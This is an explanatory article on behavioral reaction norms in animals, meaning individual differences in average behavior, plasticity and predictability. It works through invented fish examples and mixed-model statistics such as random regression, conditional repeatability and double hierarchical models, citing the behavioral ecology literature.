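# Behavioral reaction norms in animals and language models

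## What is a behavioral reaction norm, and why was it introduced?

A behavioral reaction norm is a function that gives an individual animal's expected behavior in each environment. Behavioral ecologists usually draw it as a straight line for each animal, with a feature of the environment on the horizontal axis and the behavior on the vertical axis. Biologists can then study lasting differences between individuals together with the changes each individual makes when conditions change, which they used to study separately. A similar question comes up with language models, because their answers differ from model to model and also change with the wording of the prompt.

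Suppose a researcher tests four small fish, one at a time, in a tank with a shelter at one end and food out in the open. Each trial lasts ten minutes and yields one number, the minutes the fish spends away from the shelter. In half of the trials the water is clean, and in the other half it carries the smell of a predator. Every fish goes through both conditions many times. Some made-up results:

| Fish | Clean water (average minutes) | Predator smell (average minutes) | Midpoint | Change | Scatter of single trials |
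|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 6 | 7 | −2 | within half a minute |
| B | 5 | 3 | 4 | −2 | within half a minute |
| C | 7 | 1 | 4 | −6 | within half a minute |
| D | 5 | 3 | 4 | −2 | up to three minutes either way |

Fish A's line slopes down from 8 minutes to 6. Fish B's line has the same slope but is three minutes lower throughout, so A is bolder in both conditions. The two fish differ in intercept, which is the measure of personality. An individual's intercept is its expected behavior where the researcher sets the environmental variable to zero. This is usually the average environment, in this case halfway between clean water and predator smell.

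B and C have the same intercept, but C's line falls from 7 to 1 and crosses B's. They differ in slope, the amount by which expected behavior changes per unit of environmental change. Slope measures plasticity. (The intercept depends on where the researcher puts zero. If zero were clean water, C's intercept would be 7 against B's 5, and C would look bolder.) D has the same line as B, but any single trial may land far from it, which behavioral ecologists call low predictability.

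In this literature, "personality" means less than it does in ordinary speech. *A guide for studying among-individual behavioral variation from movement data* (Hertel, Niemelä and colleagues, 2020) uses it for variation among individuals in their average behavior over repeated measurements, whatever the behavior is and whatever caused the differences. By that definition, a fish has a personality if it consistently scores above or below other fish on the measured behavior, and researchers don't first have to decide whether the tank test measures "boldness" or something else.

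### From water fleas to individual birds

The concept of a reaction norm is about a century older than its application to behavior. The zoologist Richard Woltereck introduced the term *Reaktionsnorm* in 1909, after experiments on the water flea *Daphnia* at a research station in Lunz, Austria. According to Peirson's *Richard Woltereck's Concept of Reaktionsnorm*, many zoologists of the time believed that evolution moves in jumps, and the botanist Wilhelm Johannsen had argued that selection can only sort among fixed hereditary types. Woltereck wanted to show that selection could also work on traits that vary smoothly. *Daphnia* reproduce asexually, so he could breed "pure lines" whose members all had the same genotype and raise them under different conditions. When he plotted a trait such as relative head height against nutrient level, each pure line gave its own curve.

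Accounts differ slightly on what Woltereck meant by the norm. According to Peirson, it was the full range of forms latent in one genotype, and each curve showed one aspect of that range. Crews, Weisberg and Sarkar (2015), in *Hazards inherent in interdisciplinary behavioral research*, say that Woltereck meant the whole set of curves for all the genotypes, and that biologists began to call a single curve a reaction norm only in the 1920s. On either reading, the norm belonged to genotypes. The geneticist Theodosius Dobzhansky, who brought the idea to English-speaking readers in 1937, held that an organism inherits a norm of reaction to its surroundings rather than particular characters.

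Woltereck needed genetically identical fleas because a single flea can grow up only once. Reid and Acker explain in *Properties of phenotypic plasticity in discrete threshold traits* that experimental biologists still work this way, splitting families or clones across environments and comparing the averages. People who study wild birds or mammals can seldom do that, but they can often measure the same animal repeatedly. This is enough for labile traits, such as behavior, which can change and be measured many times in the same individual. Researchers can then draw the line for an individual animal.

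Some early work of this kind was on breeding. In *Natural selection and genetic variation for reproductive reaction norms*, Brommer, Merilä and colleagues described each of 1,126 female collared flycatchers by her expected laying date in an average environment and by how far she shifted that date with the weather. In *The evolutionary ecology of individual phenotypic plasticity in wild populations*, Nussey, Wilson and Brommer then set out a general framework for measuring such differences between individuals in the wild.

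House sparrows show why it is useful to fit a separate line for each individual. In many birds, clutches get smaller as the season goes on. Perhaps the best females breed early and lay more eggs, or perhaps each female lays fewer eggs later in the season. Either would produce the same trend in the population, and records of one clutch per female could not distinguish them. *Multiple aspects of plasticity in clutch size vary among populations* (Westneat, Bókony and colleagues, 2014) used repeated records from marked females in eight populations, nearly 5,000 clutches in all. It found that individual females did adjust their clutch size to the date. Their response also depended on how many clutches they had already laid that season, so even this fairly simple trait needed more than one environmental variable.

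Reid and Acker point out that researchers often assume a reaction norm is a straight line because this keeps the mathematics manageable, and that many ecologically important traits clearly do not change linearly with the environment.

### Reversible responses and developmental effects

Moving the norm from genotypes to individuals also changed the kind of plasticity it usually describes. A fish that grows up in a pond full of predators may stay shy for the rest of its life, even in safe water. This is developmental plasticity, in which conditions early in life set a trait permanently. If a fish instead hides when it smells a predator and comes out again when the smell is gone, it shows what Reid and Acker call labile plasticity. The slope of a behavioral reaction norm normally measures this second kind. The fish's upbringing mostly affects the height of its line.

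The two kinds are hard to separate completely. *Plasticity as a developing trait* cites evidence that early experience can alter how strongly an individual responds to its environment later, so upbringing can affect the slope of the line as well as its height. The height isn't necessarily permanent either. According to *Developmental perspectives on personality*, an animal's personality at any age depends on experiences that run from before conception into adulthood, and it can change. So when behavioral ecologists describe differences as lasting, it is safest to assume they mean lasting over the period of measurement. A season of trials on adult fish provides little evidence about whether the same fish would have ranked the same way as juveniles.

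### Two lines of research and one description

For a long time, researchers used different experiments to study personality and plasticity in animals. Those interested in personality tested the same individuals more than once, holding the surroundings constant, to see whether, for example, the bolder animals stayed bolder than the others. Those interested in plasticity varied the surroundings and measured the average response, treating differences between individuals as noise. Hertel and colleagues note that ecologists who track animal movements still often treat variation around the population mean this way.

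Theory also treated personality and plasticity as separate subjects. Bell and Aubin-Horth (2010), in *What can whole genome expression data tell us about the ecology*, describe consistency as an evolutionary puzzle, since animals often benefit from being flexible. If a fish does best by feeding boldly in safe water and hiding in dangerous water, it is not obvious why some fish should be bolder than their neighbors in both. One proposed explanation was that plasticity has limits, and that personality appears where an animal can no longer adjust its behavior.

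In *Behavioural reaction norms*, Dingemanse, Kazem and colleagues (2010) instead treated an animal's average level of behavior and its responsiveness to the environment as complementary aspects of the same individual. They proposed using the reaction norm to describe both, combining ideas from behavioral ecology and quantitative genetics (the study of how traits that vary by degree are inherited). When a reaction norm is drawn as a line, its height shows the animal's average behavior and its slope shows the animal's responsiveness, so reporting only one leaves the description incomplete. Repeated measurements of known individuals across known conditions can be used to study both.

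This proposal offered a way to describe and analyze behavior, but it did not itself show that individuals of any particular species have different slopes, or explain why they would. It also has not fully merged the two literatures. *Behavioral trait (co)variances and plasticity in response to turbidity in wild zebrafish* notes that studies of plasticity still tend to follow one behavior along a gradient, while studies of how several behaviors vary together tend to stay within one environment.

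### Consistent does not have to mean unchanging

The picture of lines probably helps most with the word "consistent". *Recent models for adaptive personality differences* (Dingemanse and Wolf, 2010) uses it to mean that individuals keep their rank order along an environmental gradient, however much each of them changes. Fish A and B both spend two minutes less in the open when they smell a predator, but A spends three minutes more there than B with or without the smell. Their lines slope but are parallel, so their ranking holds. The fish are a counterexample to the claim in *New perspectives in behavioural development* (Trillmich, Günther and colleagues, 2015) that stable, repeatable traits imply reduced plasticity.

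The sparrows come close to a real case. Westneat and colleagues found that females adjusted their clutches, but they found no evidence that females within a population differed in slope. (That is weaker than showing the slopes to be equal.)

The lines for fish B and C cross. C is ahead of B in clean water, 7 minutes to 5, but behind it when a predator is present, 1 minute to 3, so which fish is bolder depends on the environment. When individuals respond differently to the same environmental change, their lines are not parallel, and biologists call this an individual-by-environment interaction, or I×E. Grunst and Grunst (2024), in *Animal personality in multiple stressor environments*, stress that with non-parallel lines both the ranking of individuals and the amount of variation among them may change from one environment to the next. Non-parallel lines don't have to cross, though. Hertel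 and colleagues describe perch that all swam more in warmer water but by different amounts, so the differences between individuals grew with the temperature.

*Consistent individual differences and population plasticity in network-derived sociality* distinguishes I×E from plasticity in the population as a whole. A population is plastic if its mean changes along the gradient, but there is I×E only if individuals differ in how they respond to the gradient. The four fish together average 6.25 minutes in clean water and 3.25 with the predator smell, but no individual fish drops by that three-minute average. If the differences in slope are also heritable, there is a genotype-by-environment interaction, which Woltereck's pure lines had shown for head height. I×E alone doesn't show whether genes or experience made the animals different.

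### How much of behavior lasting differences account for

The usual measure of lasting differences between animals is repeatability, the share of the total variance in a behavior that those differences account for. It ranges from 0, where knowing which animal it is doesn't help predict the behavior, to 1, where each animal behaves the same way every time but the animals differ from one another.

Repeatability is well below 1 for most behaviors. Hertel and colleagues put the average across species and behaviors at about 0.4, and *Personality over ontogeny in zebra finches* cites two meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of earlier studies) with averages of around 0.4 and 0.48. The meta-analysis with the lower average pooled 759 estimates from 98 species, and these varied widely. Aggression was among the more repeatable behaviors and mate preference among the least. Repeatability was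 also higher in the field than in the laboratory, although one might expect the more changeable surroundings to make animals less consistent.

An average of 0.4 is strong evidence that individuals differ. It also means that about 60 percent of the variance lies within individuals, across repeated observations of the same animal. Some of that variance will be a response to conditions the researcher recorded, some a response to unrecorded ones, and some measurement error or random variation. For example, in *Consistency and flexibility of character in free-ranging male African elephants*, social context accounted for more of the variance than individual identity did, with 27 percent compared to 14 percent for aggression and 21 percent compared to 17 percent for friendly behavior.

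Repeatability also depends on how the analysis treats the environment. Fish A and B show this if we ignore the small scatter in their trials. If the researcher pools all the trials regardless of predator smell, the difference between the fish makes up just under 70 percent of the variance, and the drop that both fish share makes up the rest. If the researcher first subtracts the shared drop, all the remaining variance is between the fish and repeatability is 1. Trillmich and colleagues are therefore right that pooled repeatability falls as the animals become more plastic.

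Fish B and C both average 4 minutes in the open over the two conditions, so their repeatability is zero, the same as for two identical fish. It stays at zero after the researcher subtracts their average response to the predator. But C cuts its time in the open by three times as much as B does, which a researcher would see by fitting a separate line to each fish.

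## How is an individual's line estimated?

The averages for fish A to D came without error, so anyone could draw their lines by joining two points. With real animals, a researcher has a few scattered trials for each individual, and often more for some than for others. Behavioral ecologists usually handle this with a random regression, a mixed-effects statistical model that estimates the population's average line together with the spread of individual lines around it. ("Mixed effects" means that some terms in the equation are the same for every animal while others differ from animal to animal.)

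Suppose the researcher now tests many fish at several strengths of predator smell. The strength is x, where −2 is the weakest smell, 0 is the average and 2 is the strongest.

### Individual intercepts only

The simplest version of the equation leaves out the smell. It describes the minutes that fish i spends in the open on trial j as

zᵢⱼ = μ + aᵢ + eᵢⱼ

Here μ is the population average, say 5 minutes. The term aᵢ is the fish's lasting deviation from that average, so a fish with aᵢ = 0.8 has an expected value of 5.8 minutes. The residual eᵢⱼ is what remains on one trial, including any response to conditions that the equation leaves out. Researchers usually assume that aᵢ and eᵢⱼ are normally distributed with mean zero and variances σa² and σe², respectively. Repeatability is then σa² / (σa² + σe²).

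The shared distribution affects what the researcher should conclude about each fish. Take σa² = 1 and σe² = 1.5, and suppose a fish averages 3 minutes above the population over two trials. Very few fish lie that far out, and two lucky trials could easily account for part of the gap. The best prediction of aᵢ is the observed deviation multiplied by

nσa² / (nσa² + σe²)

where n is the number of trials. With two trials the multiplier is 0.57, so the prediction is 1.7 minutes instead of 3. If the fish kept up the same average for ten trials, the prediction would rise to 2.6. Statisticians call this partial pooling: noisy individual estimates move toward the population average, and they move further when there are fewer trials behind them. O'Dea, Noble and Nakagawa (2021), in *Unifying individual differences in personality, predictability, and plasticity*, advise anyone who uses such predictions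 in a further analysis to carry their uncertainty along. Otherwise a fish with two trials looks as well known as a fish with fifty.

### Adding the slopes

If every fish responded to the smell in the same way, one extra term, βx, would be enough, and the lines would be parallel. β is the population's average slope, say −0.5 minutes per unit of smell. To let the slopes differ, the researcher gives each fish its own deviation bᵢ from that average:

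zᵢⱼ = (μ + aᵢ) + (β + bᵢ)xᵢⱼ + eᵢⱼ

This is the random regression equation, where xᵢⱼ is the strength of the smell on that trial. The first bracket is the fish's intercept and the second is its slope. For example, fish E has aᵢ = 0.8 and bᵢ = 0.6, so its line is 5.8 + 0.1x and it hardly responds to the smell. Fish F has aᵢ = 0.2 and bᵢ = −0.4, so its line is 5.2 − 0.9x, which drops steeply as the smell gets stronger.

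Each fish now has two deviations, which may be related, so researchers assume that the pairs of a and b follow a joint normal distribution. Three numbers describe the spread of this distribution: the variance of the intercepts (σa²), the variance of the slopes (σb²) and the covariance between them (σab). If σab is positive, fish with high intercepts tend to have above-average slopes.

O'Dea and colleagues distinguish a higher slope from a stronger response. When the average slope is −0.5, a fish whose slope is 0.5 above average has a slope of zero and doesn't respond to the smell. So in this population a positive σab would mean that the bolder fish mostly change less. The residual variance σe² is still the same for every fish, although real animals may differ in that too.

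When slopes differ between individuals, leaving out the b's makes the estimate of β look more certain than it is. Schielzeth (2008) explains that more trials on the same fish pin down that fish's slope but add little information about the average slope in the population, which requires more fish. A model with individual intercepts and a single shared slope treats twenty fish with fifty trials each as a thousand independent pieces of evidence about β.

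Fitting a line to each fish separately and comparing the slopes exaggerates the differences between fish, because each fitted slope contains noise. Suppose every fish has one trial at each of x = −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. With a residual variance of 1.5, the sampling error in each fitted slope has a variance of 0.15. If the true slope variance is 0.3, the fitted slopes will have an expected variance of 0.45, which is 50% too high. Random regression can separate the noise from the real differences because it estimates both together. Morrissey and Liefting likewise conclude that mixed-effects methods support more robust inferences about reaction norms than analyses in several steps.

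van de Pol and Wright (2009), in *A simple method for distinguishing within- versus between-subject effects using mixed models*, give a demonstration. They simulated four data sets, each with 50 subjects and five observations per subject, and gave all the subjects in a data set exactly the same slope. The lines through each subject's five points still had visibly different slopes. Random regression nevertheless put the slope variance between 0 and 0.23, never clearly above zero. In a fifth data set they gave the subjects a real slope variance of 1.5, and the estimate was 1.43.

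### Animals that live in different conditions

In a tank, the researcher decides how much predator smell each fish gets, but wild animals differ in the conditions they meet. Suppose bold fish tend to live in ponds full of predators, perhaps because shy fish have left. Across all the fish, time in the open might then increase with the strength of the smell, even though each fish hides more whenever the smell gets stronger.

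Individual intercepts don't solve this problem, because they allow for differences between animals in z but not in x. Van de Pol and Wright found that many biologists thought the intercepts did solve it.

The remedy is within-individual centering. The researcher splits x into the animal's own average, x̄ᵢ, and the distance of each trial from that average:

zᵢⱼ = μ + aᵢ + βW(xᵢⱼ − x̄ᵢ) + βB x̄ᵢ + eᵢⱼ

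βW measures how an individual's behavior changes when its conditions change. βB measures how animals from different average conditions differ from one another. To let individuals respond differently, the researcher replaces βW with βW + bᵢ, as before.

The four simulated data sets show why the split is necessary. The table's "uncentered" column gives the slope from an equation with individual intercepts and ordinary x.

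| True βW | True βB | Uncentered slope | Estimated βW | Estimated βB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.04 | 1.11 | 0.99 |
| 0 | 2 | 1.07 | 0.25 | 2.09 |
| 2 | 0 | 1.01 | 1.83 | −0.05 |
| −1 | 1 | −0.21 | −1.12 | 0.93 |

The uncentered slope is nearly the same in the first three rows, even though individuals don't respond to x at all in the second row and their response accounts for the whole pattern in the third. In the last row, two real effects of opposite sign nearly cancel, and van de Pol and Wright found no significant relationship when they used the ordinary analysis.

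Ramakers, Visser and Gienapp (2019), in *Quantifying individual variation in reaction norms*, used the split to study when great tits lay their eggs. Their equation has separate terms for the average spring temperature over a female's breeding years and for how much warmer or colder each year was than that average. The first term reflects females that lay early because their few breeding years all happened to be warm, while the second reflects females that lay earlier in their warmer years than in their colder ones.

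Centering assumes that each animal responds to conditions relative to its own average. Westneat, Araya-Ajoy and Allegue (2020) examined this assumption with simulations in *Collision between biological process and statistical analysis revealed by mean-centering*. But a fish in a dangerous pond might respond to the absolute strength of the smell. Then part of its response, bᵢx̄ᵢ, ends up in its estimated intercept, and two fish with the same true intercept can seem to have different personalities because they live in different ponds.

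Westneat and colleagues simulated three such processes, and no single equation recovered every parameter under all of them. The equations most often misestimated the variance among animals in the behavior itself, on which repeatability depends. Whether to center therefore depends on what the animals respond to, which field researchers may not know. An experiment that exposes every animal to the same conditions avoids the choice, because x̄ᵢ is then the same for all of them.

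### Why two trials can't give a slope

It might seem enough to test each fish once in the weakest smell and once in the strongest, and subtract. But the difference between those two trials is

(β + bᵢ)(x₂ − x₁) + (eᵢ₂ − eᵢ₁)

and the researcher sees only the total. A fish that drops by four minutes may have a steep slope, or it may have had a good first trial and a bad second one.

Testing more fish doesn't help if each fish has only one trial at each of two strengths. The data provide only the variance at each strength and the covariance between them, but the equation has four unknowns (σa², σb², σab and σe²), so different answers fit equally well. Suppose the true values are σa² = 1, σb² = 0.3, σab = 0.2 and σe² = 1.5. A population with σa² = 1.4, σb² = 0.4, σab = 0.2 and σe² = 0.7 would produce the same variances and covariance at x = −2 and x = 2, even though its fish differ more in slope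 and are much less noisy.

Repeating the trials within each environment separates slope differences from noise, because two trials of the same fish in the same water differ only by noise. Mitchell and Houslay (2020), in *Context-dependent trait covariances*, therefore ask for at least two measurements of each individual in each environment when researchers study how the environment changes the links between behaviors. If x is continuous, researchers can instead test different fish at different pairs of strengths, some close together and some far apart. The effect of slope differences grows with the distance between the two strengths, while the noise stays the same size.

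*Limited evidence that body size shrinking and shape-shifting alleviate thermoregulatory pressures*, a study of metabolism and temperature, reports the repeatability of metabolic responses to cold. The same calculation wasn't possible for responses to heat, because each of those slopes came from only two measurements.

### How much individuals differ at each point

Once slopes differ, the lines are closer together in some places than in others. To see by how much, write a fish's expected behavior at a given x as

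(μ + βx) + (aᵢ + bᵢx)

The first bracket is the same for every fish, so all the differences among fish come from the second. The variance of a sum is the two variances plus twice the covariance. Multiplying b by x multiplies its variance by x² and its covariance with a by x. The variance among individuals at x is therefore

σa² + 2xσab + x²σb²

Dividing this by itself plus σe² gives the repeatability at that point on the gradient, which Nakagawa, Westneat and colleagues, in *Understanding different types of repeatability and intra-class correlation*, call conditional repeatability. With the same invented values as before (σa² = 1, σb² = 0.3, σab = 0.2 and σe² = 1.5), the results are:

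| Strength of smell (x) | Variance among fish | Residual variance | Repeatability |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 1 − 0.8 + 1.2 = 1.4 | 1.5 | 0.48 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 1 + 0.8 + 1.2 = 3.0 | 1.5 | 0.67 |

A team that tested these fish only in the strongest smell would report that their boldness is highly repeatable, while a team that used the average smell would report an ordinary repeatability of 0.40. Both would be right, because the fish are equally noisy in every smell but their lines are more spread out in the strongest one.

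The lines are closest together at x = −σab/σb², which is −0.67 here, and repeatability there is 0.37. When the covariance is positive, this point is below zero, and the lines fan out as x increases from there.

Nakagawa and colleagues note that researchers have rarely explored conditional repeatability. Calculating repeatability in the usual way from the intercept variance of a random regression gives the value at x = 0, which is often an arbitrary point. The fisheries paper *Context dependency of trait repeatability and its relevance for management and conservation* presents conditional repeatability as a possible way to find the conditions in which individuals differ most.

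Researchers who want a single repeatability can average the variance among individuals over the whole range of conditions. Nakagawa and colleagues call the result marginalized repeatability. If the fish have equally many trials at −2, 0 and 2, the average variance among them is 1.8, which gives a repeatability of 0.55 when the total variance excludes the shared response to the smell. This value depends on the mix of conditions, so it is useful only if the trials resemble the conditions the animals normally meet.

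If the researcher instead assumes parallel lines, the differences in slope count as noise. With many trials per fish, the estimated repeatability is then about 0.30, which is lower than the true value at any point on the gradient.

### Whether the same individuals stay ahead

High repeatability in two environments doesn't mean that the same individuals come out ahead in both. For that, the researcher needs the covariance between a fish's expected behavior at one strength of smell, x₁, and its expected behavior at another, x₂. Multiplying out (aᵢ + bᵢx₁) and (aᵢ + bᵢx₂) term by term gives

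σa² + (x₁ + x₂)σab + x₁x₂σb²

For x₁ = −2 and x₂ = 2, the middle term is zero, so the covariance is 1 − 1.2 = −0.2. Dividing this by the square root of the product of the two variances, √(1.4 × 3.0), gives a correlation of about −0.10.

So the fish differ reliably in the weakest smell and even more reliably in the strongest, but knowing which ones are bold in the first is almost no help in predicting which are bold in the second. The lines for fish E and F cross, like those for B and C earlier. F is bolder in the weakest smell (7.0 minutes against 5.6), and E is bolder in the strongest (6.0 against 3.4).

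The correlation depends on how far apart the two environments are. In the same population, it is 0.81 between x = 0 and x = 2. Slopes can differ without lowering the correlation if the lines fan out so regularly that no individual changes rank.

Real data often resemble the invented example more than one might expect. In *Variation in plasticity of personality traits*, Brommer (2013) calculated cross-environment correlations from 16 sets of estimates in nine published random regression studies, which hardly anyone had done. Half of the correlations were below 0.4, although the behaviors had decent repeatability under different conditions. These correlations depend on the lines that the original researchers fitted, and would have differed for other pairs of environments. Even so, they make it hard to treat decent repeatability as proof that bold animals stay bold when conditions change.

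Researchers can also estimate the correlation without drawing a line, by treating the behavior in each environment as a separate trait and measuring how strongly the traits correlate across individuals. Mitchell and Houslay describe this "character state" approach and show that with two environments it is mathematically equivalent to a random regression. It suits conditions that have no natural order, while a line suits a continuous variable such as temperature. In one study they cite, of guppies under simulated predation risk, these correlations were as low as 0.42.

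Araya Ajoy (2015), in *Multi-level variation in labile characters*, used this approach on wild great tits. Observers placed a stuffed male great tit near a male's nest box, played recorded song, and noted what the resident did. Each year they aimed to test each male twice while his mate was laying and twice while she was incubating. Among the 365 males, the correlation between the two periods was 0.51 for how closely a male approached, 0.58 for his calls and 0.45 for his songs. Repeated tests let the analysis separate lasting differences between males from the noise of single tests, and the uncertainty ranges for all three correlations excluded 1. Males that were more aggressive in one period tended to be more aggressive in the other, but their ranking changed a fair amount.

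### Moving the zero point

The researcher also has to decide where x is zero. If she puts zero at the weakest smell instead of the average one, the lines stay the same, but each fish's intercept is now the height of its line at the old x = −2, so the intercept's deviation is aᵢ − 2bᵢ.

The variance of these new intercepts is 1.4, as in the table. Their covariance with the slopes is σab − 2σb², or 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4. The correlation between intercept and slope therefore changes from

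0.2 / √(1 × 0.3) = 0.37

to

−0.4 / √(1.4 × 0.3) = −0.62

The researcher would write that bolder fish tend to hold their ground as the smell gets stronger if she set zero at the average smell, but that bolder fish retreat more if she set it at the weakest smell. Both statements are true of the same lines, because "bolder" means bolder at whichever smell level is set to zero.

Moving zero to a point c on the old scale changes the covariance between intercept and slope to σab + cσb². The covariance stays the same only if the slope variance, σb², is zero, meaning all the lines are parallel. So if personality is defined as the intercept and slopes differ, how animals differ in personality depends on which environment is set to zero.

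Putting zero at the average environment, as most researchers do, doesn't fully solve the problem. Araya Ajoy favors this convention partly because it makes studies easier to compare, but each study's average depends on the conditions it sampled. If a second team tested the same fish evenly between x = −2 and x = 0, its average environment would be x = −1. The correlation between intercept and slope would then be −0.19, compared with 0.37 for the first team. Even if neither team made a mistake, they would publish opposite conclusions about whether bolder fish tend to have higher or lower slopes.

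This affects how to interpret studies of whether personality predicts plasticity. O'Dea and colleagues cite, for example, a marine gastropod in which bolder individuals were less plastic in response to changes in tide and temperature. A result like this is hard to interpret without knowing the conditions at which the researchers measured boldness. Repeatability at a named strength of smell and the correlation between behavior at two named strengths don't change when the zero point moves, so they avoid this problem.

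Mitchell and Houslay argue that researchers should choose the reference environment for biological reasons. If aggression matters most in the breeding season, zero should represent breeding-season conditions. In a test that repeatedly presents an animal with an unfamiliar object, they would put zero at the first trial. By the middle of the series the object is no longer new, so an intercept set there may have little to do with boldness.

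## What does individual predictability add?

Fish B and D from the first example have the same intercept and slope, which don't show how much each fish varies from trial to trial. Both average 3 minutes in the open when they smell a predator, but B's trials stay within half a minute of that, while D's can be three minutes off. Suppose a real predator catches any fish that stays out for more than 5 minutes. B never stays out longer than 3.5 minutes when it smells a predator, so it survives. D sometimes stays out for nearly 6, so the predator eventually catches it.

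Scatter also affects how much a researcher can learn from a few trials. The earlier example of partial pooling used a residual variance of 1.5 for every fish, so a fish that averaged 3 minutes above the population over two trials had a predicted deviation of 1.7 minutes, whether it was steady or erratic. If a steady fish instead has a residual variance of 0.25 and an erratic one has 4, the best predictions from the same two trials are 2.7 minutes for the steady fish and 1.0 minute for the erratic one.

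### A second equation

A double hierarchical model estimates predictability along with the lines. It keeps the random regression equation for expected behavior and adds a second equation for the residual standard deviation of fish i, written σᵢ:

ln σᵢ = γ + cᵢ

Here γ sets the scatter of a typical fish, and cᵢ is the lasting deviation of fish i from it. The logarithm keeps σᵢ positive whatever value cᵢ takes. It also means that adding to cᵢ multiplies σᵢ, so a fish with cᵢ = 0.69 scatters twice as much as a typical fish, and one with cᵢ = −0.69 scatters half as much. Researchers usually assume the c's are normally distributed with mean zero and variance ω². The model is "double" because individuals have their own deviations in both equations. Social and medical scientists call the same method location-scale regression.

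The second equation can include the environment too:

ln σᵢⱼ = γ + δxᵢⱼ + cᵢ

If δ is positive, all the fish become more erratic as the predator smell gets stronger. Researchers have good reason to include this term, because they could otherwise mistake changing scatter for differences in slope.

Fitting both equations together gives each fish three deviations (a, b and c), and the correlations between them show whether, for example, bolder fish are more erratic. The signs are easy to misread, because a positive correlation between a and c means that fish with high intercepts scatter more and are therefore less predictable. O'Dea and colleagues prefer to reverse the sign when they report such correlations. They also write the second equation for the logarithm of the residual variance instead of the logarithm of the standard deviation. This doubles every c and quadruples the variance of the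 c's, so anyone comparing studies has to check which version each one used.

The worked example uses repeated measurements of several behaviors in the same zebrafish. A fish's predictability in one behavior was related to its predictability in others and, to some extent, to its average behavior and plasticity. An analysis with a single residual variance for all the fish would not have shown these relationships.

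The method needs a lot of data. If a fish's scores are normally distributed, the sampling error in the logarithm of its estimated standard deviation is roughly 1/√(2(n − 1)), where n is the number of trials. That is about 0.35 with five trials and 0.24 with ten, so a fish can easily look a third more erratic than it is. The double hierarchical model accounts for this noise, as random regression does for slopes, but it needs many animals. In *Towards powerful experimental and statistical approaches to study intraindividual variability*, Mitchell, Fanson and colleagues (2016) estimated that a statistically powerful analysis needs at least around 50 individuals with ten measurements each, and they knew of no earlier study that had reached this minimum.

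### How much animals differ

To compare studies, researchers use the coefficient of variation in predictability, or CV_P. It is the standard deviation of the individual σᵢ's divided by their mean. When ln σᵢ is normally distributed with variance ω², this works out as

CV_P = √(exp(ω²) − 1)

A CV_P of zero means that all the animals are equally predictable. For small values, CV_P is nearly the same as ω.

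In *Understanding the unexplained*, Mitchell, Beckmann and Biro (2021) calculated CV_P for 64 sets of measurements, mostly of behavior but also of metabolism and hormones, from 39 studies. They wanted each set to have at least 20 animals with five measurements each, and they reanalyzed the raw data where necessary. The overall CV_P was 0.26, with an uncertainty range of 0.21 to 0.31.

Solving the formula for ω gives 0.256 when CV_P is 0.26. An animal one standard deviation above average on the log scale therefore has a residual standard deviation exp(0.256), or about 1.3, times the typical one. In the invented fish population, where the typical residual standard deviation is about 1.2 minutes, such a fish would have one of 1.6 minutes, and a fish equally far below average would have one of 0.95 minutes.

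Individual estimates ran from 0.03 to 0.76. The table shows what such values mean.

| CV_P | Source of the value | Scatter one standard deviation above average, relative to a typical animal | Scatter one standard deviation above average, relative to one below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | Lowest estimate in the 2021 analysis | 1.03 times | 1.06 times |
| 0.26 | Overall value in the 2021 analysis | 1.3 times | 1.7 times |
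| 0.43 | Guppies in the 2016 study | 1.5 times | 2.3 times |
| 0.76 | Highest estimate in the 2021 analysis | 2.0 times | 3.9 times |

The overall figure is less certain than its narrow range suggests, because Mitchell and colleagues searched for studies informally. They gathered datasets over five years, partly through alerts for papers that cited earlier work on the subject. A formal search afterward found 173 papers with 12 usable datasets, all of which they already had. This is reassuring about the search terms but doesn't show that the 39 studies are representative, and they call their results indicative only.

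The guppy value comes from a study designed for the purpose. An observer counted how many grid lines each of 104 male guppies crossed in two minutes, about five times a week for three weeks. The fish lived alone in tanks that hid their neighbors from view, and the temperature a typical fish experienced varied by only 0.65°C over the experiment. The analysis gave each fish a separate average for each week, so that a fish that slowly became more active wouldn't look erratic. The differences in scatter were still large, with a CV_P of 0.43 (0.36 to 0.53). A fish two standard deviations above average in scatter would have 28 times the residual variance of a fish two standard deviations below.

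### Whether bold animals are more predictable

Bold animals could plausibly be either more or less predictable than shy ones. A bold animal already runs a high risk, so occasionally acting even more boldly could kill it, and selection might favor bold animals that are also predictable. But erratic behavior could protect a bold animal by making it harder for a predator to anticipate.

The 2021 analysis found only weak links on average. Bolder animals tended to be less predictable (a correlation of 0.24 between boldness and scatter), and more active animals tended to be more predictable (−0.15 between activity and scatter). Both uncertainty ranges included zero, and the results varied so much between studies that even the direction was inconsistent. There was also little sign that animals erratic in one trait were erratic in others. Across 19 pairs of traits, the average correlation in scatter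 was 0.14, again with a range that included zero. The zebrafish result may therefore not generalize.

Horváth, Garamszegi and Herczeg (2023), in *Phylogenetic meta-analysis reveals system-specific behavioural type–behavioural predictability correlations*, repeated the analysis using a systematic search and 93 estimates from 44 species. The average link between behavior and predictability was again close to zero, but about two-thirds of the estimates were statistically significant, some positive and some negative. Ignoring the sign, the average strength was equivalent to a correlation of about 0.52, compared to 0.13 in simulated data with no real link. So the near-zero average mostly reflects strong positive and negative links that cancel out. For example, bolder hermit crabs were more predictable in how soon they came out of their shells, while bolder rock agamas (a lizard) were less predictable.

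The team proposes that selection favors different combinations in different places. The results fit this explanation, but the studies also differed in their tests and settings, and none of that variation shows how selection acted.

How predictable an animal appears can also depend on the scale of measurement. Suppose one fish usually spends between 1 and 4 minutes in the open, and another between 2 and 8. In minutes, the second fish's times vary twice as much. On a logarithmic scale, the two are equally predictable, because each one's longest time is four times its shortest. Many behavioral measures can't go below zero, which leaves animals with low averages less room to vary. Both meta-analyses used logarithms for most such measures for this reason. When an individual study finds a strong link between average behavior and predictability, the scale may explain part of it.

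### Heat, predators and hormones

Predictability can change with conditions, just as average behavior can. In an early study that measured all three components together, Briffa, Bridger and Biro (2013) observed hermit crabs at different temperatures. The crabs appeared to become less predictable at higher temperatures, and bolder crabs were more predictable. The analysis fitted a separate residual variance for each crab without assuming that these variances came from a shared distribution, so it does not estimate CV_P.

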